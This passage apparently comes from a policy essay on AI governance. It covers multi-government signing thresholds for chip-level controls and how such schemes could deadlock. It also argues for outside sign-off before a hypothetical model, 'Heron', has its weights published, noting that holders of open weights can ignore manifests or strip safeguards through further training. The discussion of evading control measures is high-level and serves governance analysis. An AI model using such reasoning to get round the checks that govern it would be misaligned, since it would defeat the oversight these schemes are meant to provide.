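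States that share control of chips could reach a deadlock. If five governments hold keys and four must sign each update, any two can block a change, including an urgent repair to a flaw that lets people evade the rules. If only three must sign, three allies can impose new rules on the other two, who would then have good reason to make their own chips. The designers also have to choose what a chip does during a deadlock. Keeping the old rules leaves known flaws in place, while stopping the chip would let two governments shut down everyone's AI.

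### Open weights

Publishing the weights is the hardest case, because anyone with the files can ignore an expired manifest, a revoked signature or a missing licence. They can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. An outside signer should therefore judge the most dangerous version that others could readily make from the weights, not just the version the company has prepared.

A veto at one company has limited effect, though. RUSI notes that open models are now much closer to the leading closed ones in cybersecurity tests, and that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. If an equally capable open model already exists, refusing to publish Heron prevents little harm. Open models also have benefits that a cautious signer might undervalue. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, for example, and a government that uses open weights can't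 lose access overnight as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

The case for an outside signature is even stronger for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the model, because a mistake can't be undone and waiting usually does less harm. Heron's company could offer the model as a hosted service for three months before publishing the weights. This would give outsiders time to find problems that the first tests missed, much as METR's view of Opus 4.6 rested partly on evidence that appeared after that model's release. If the outsiders still refused to sign, the company could keep Heron as a hosted service, which it can switch off.
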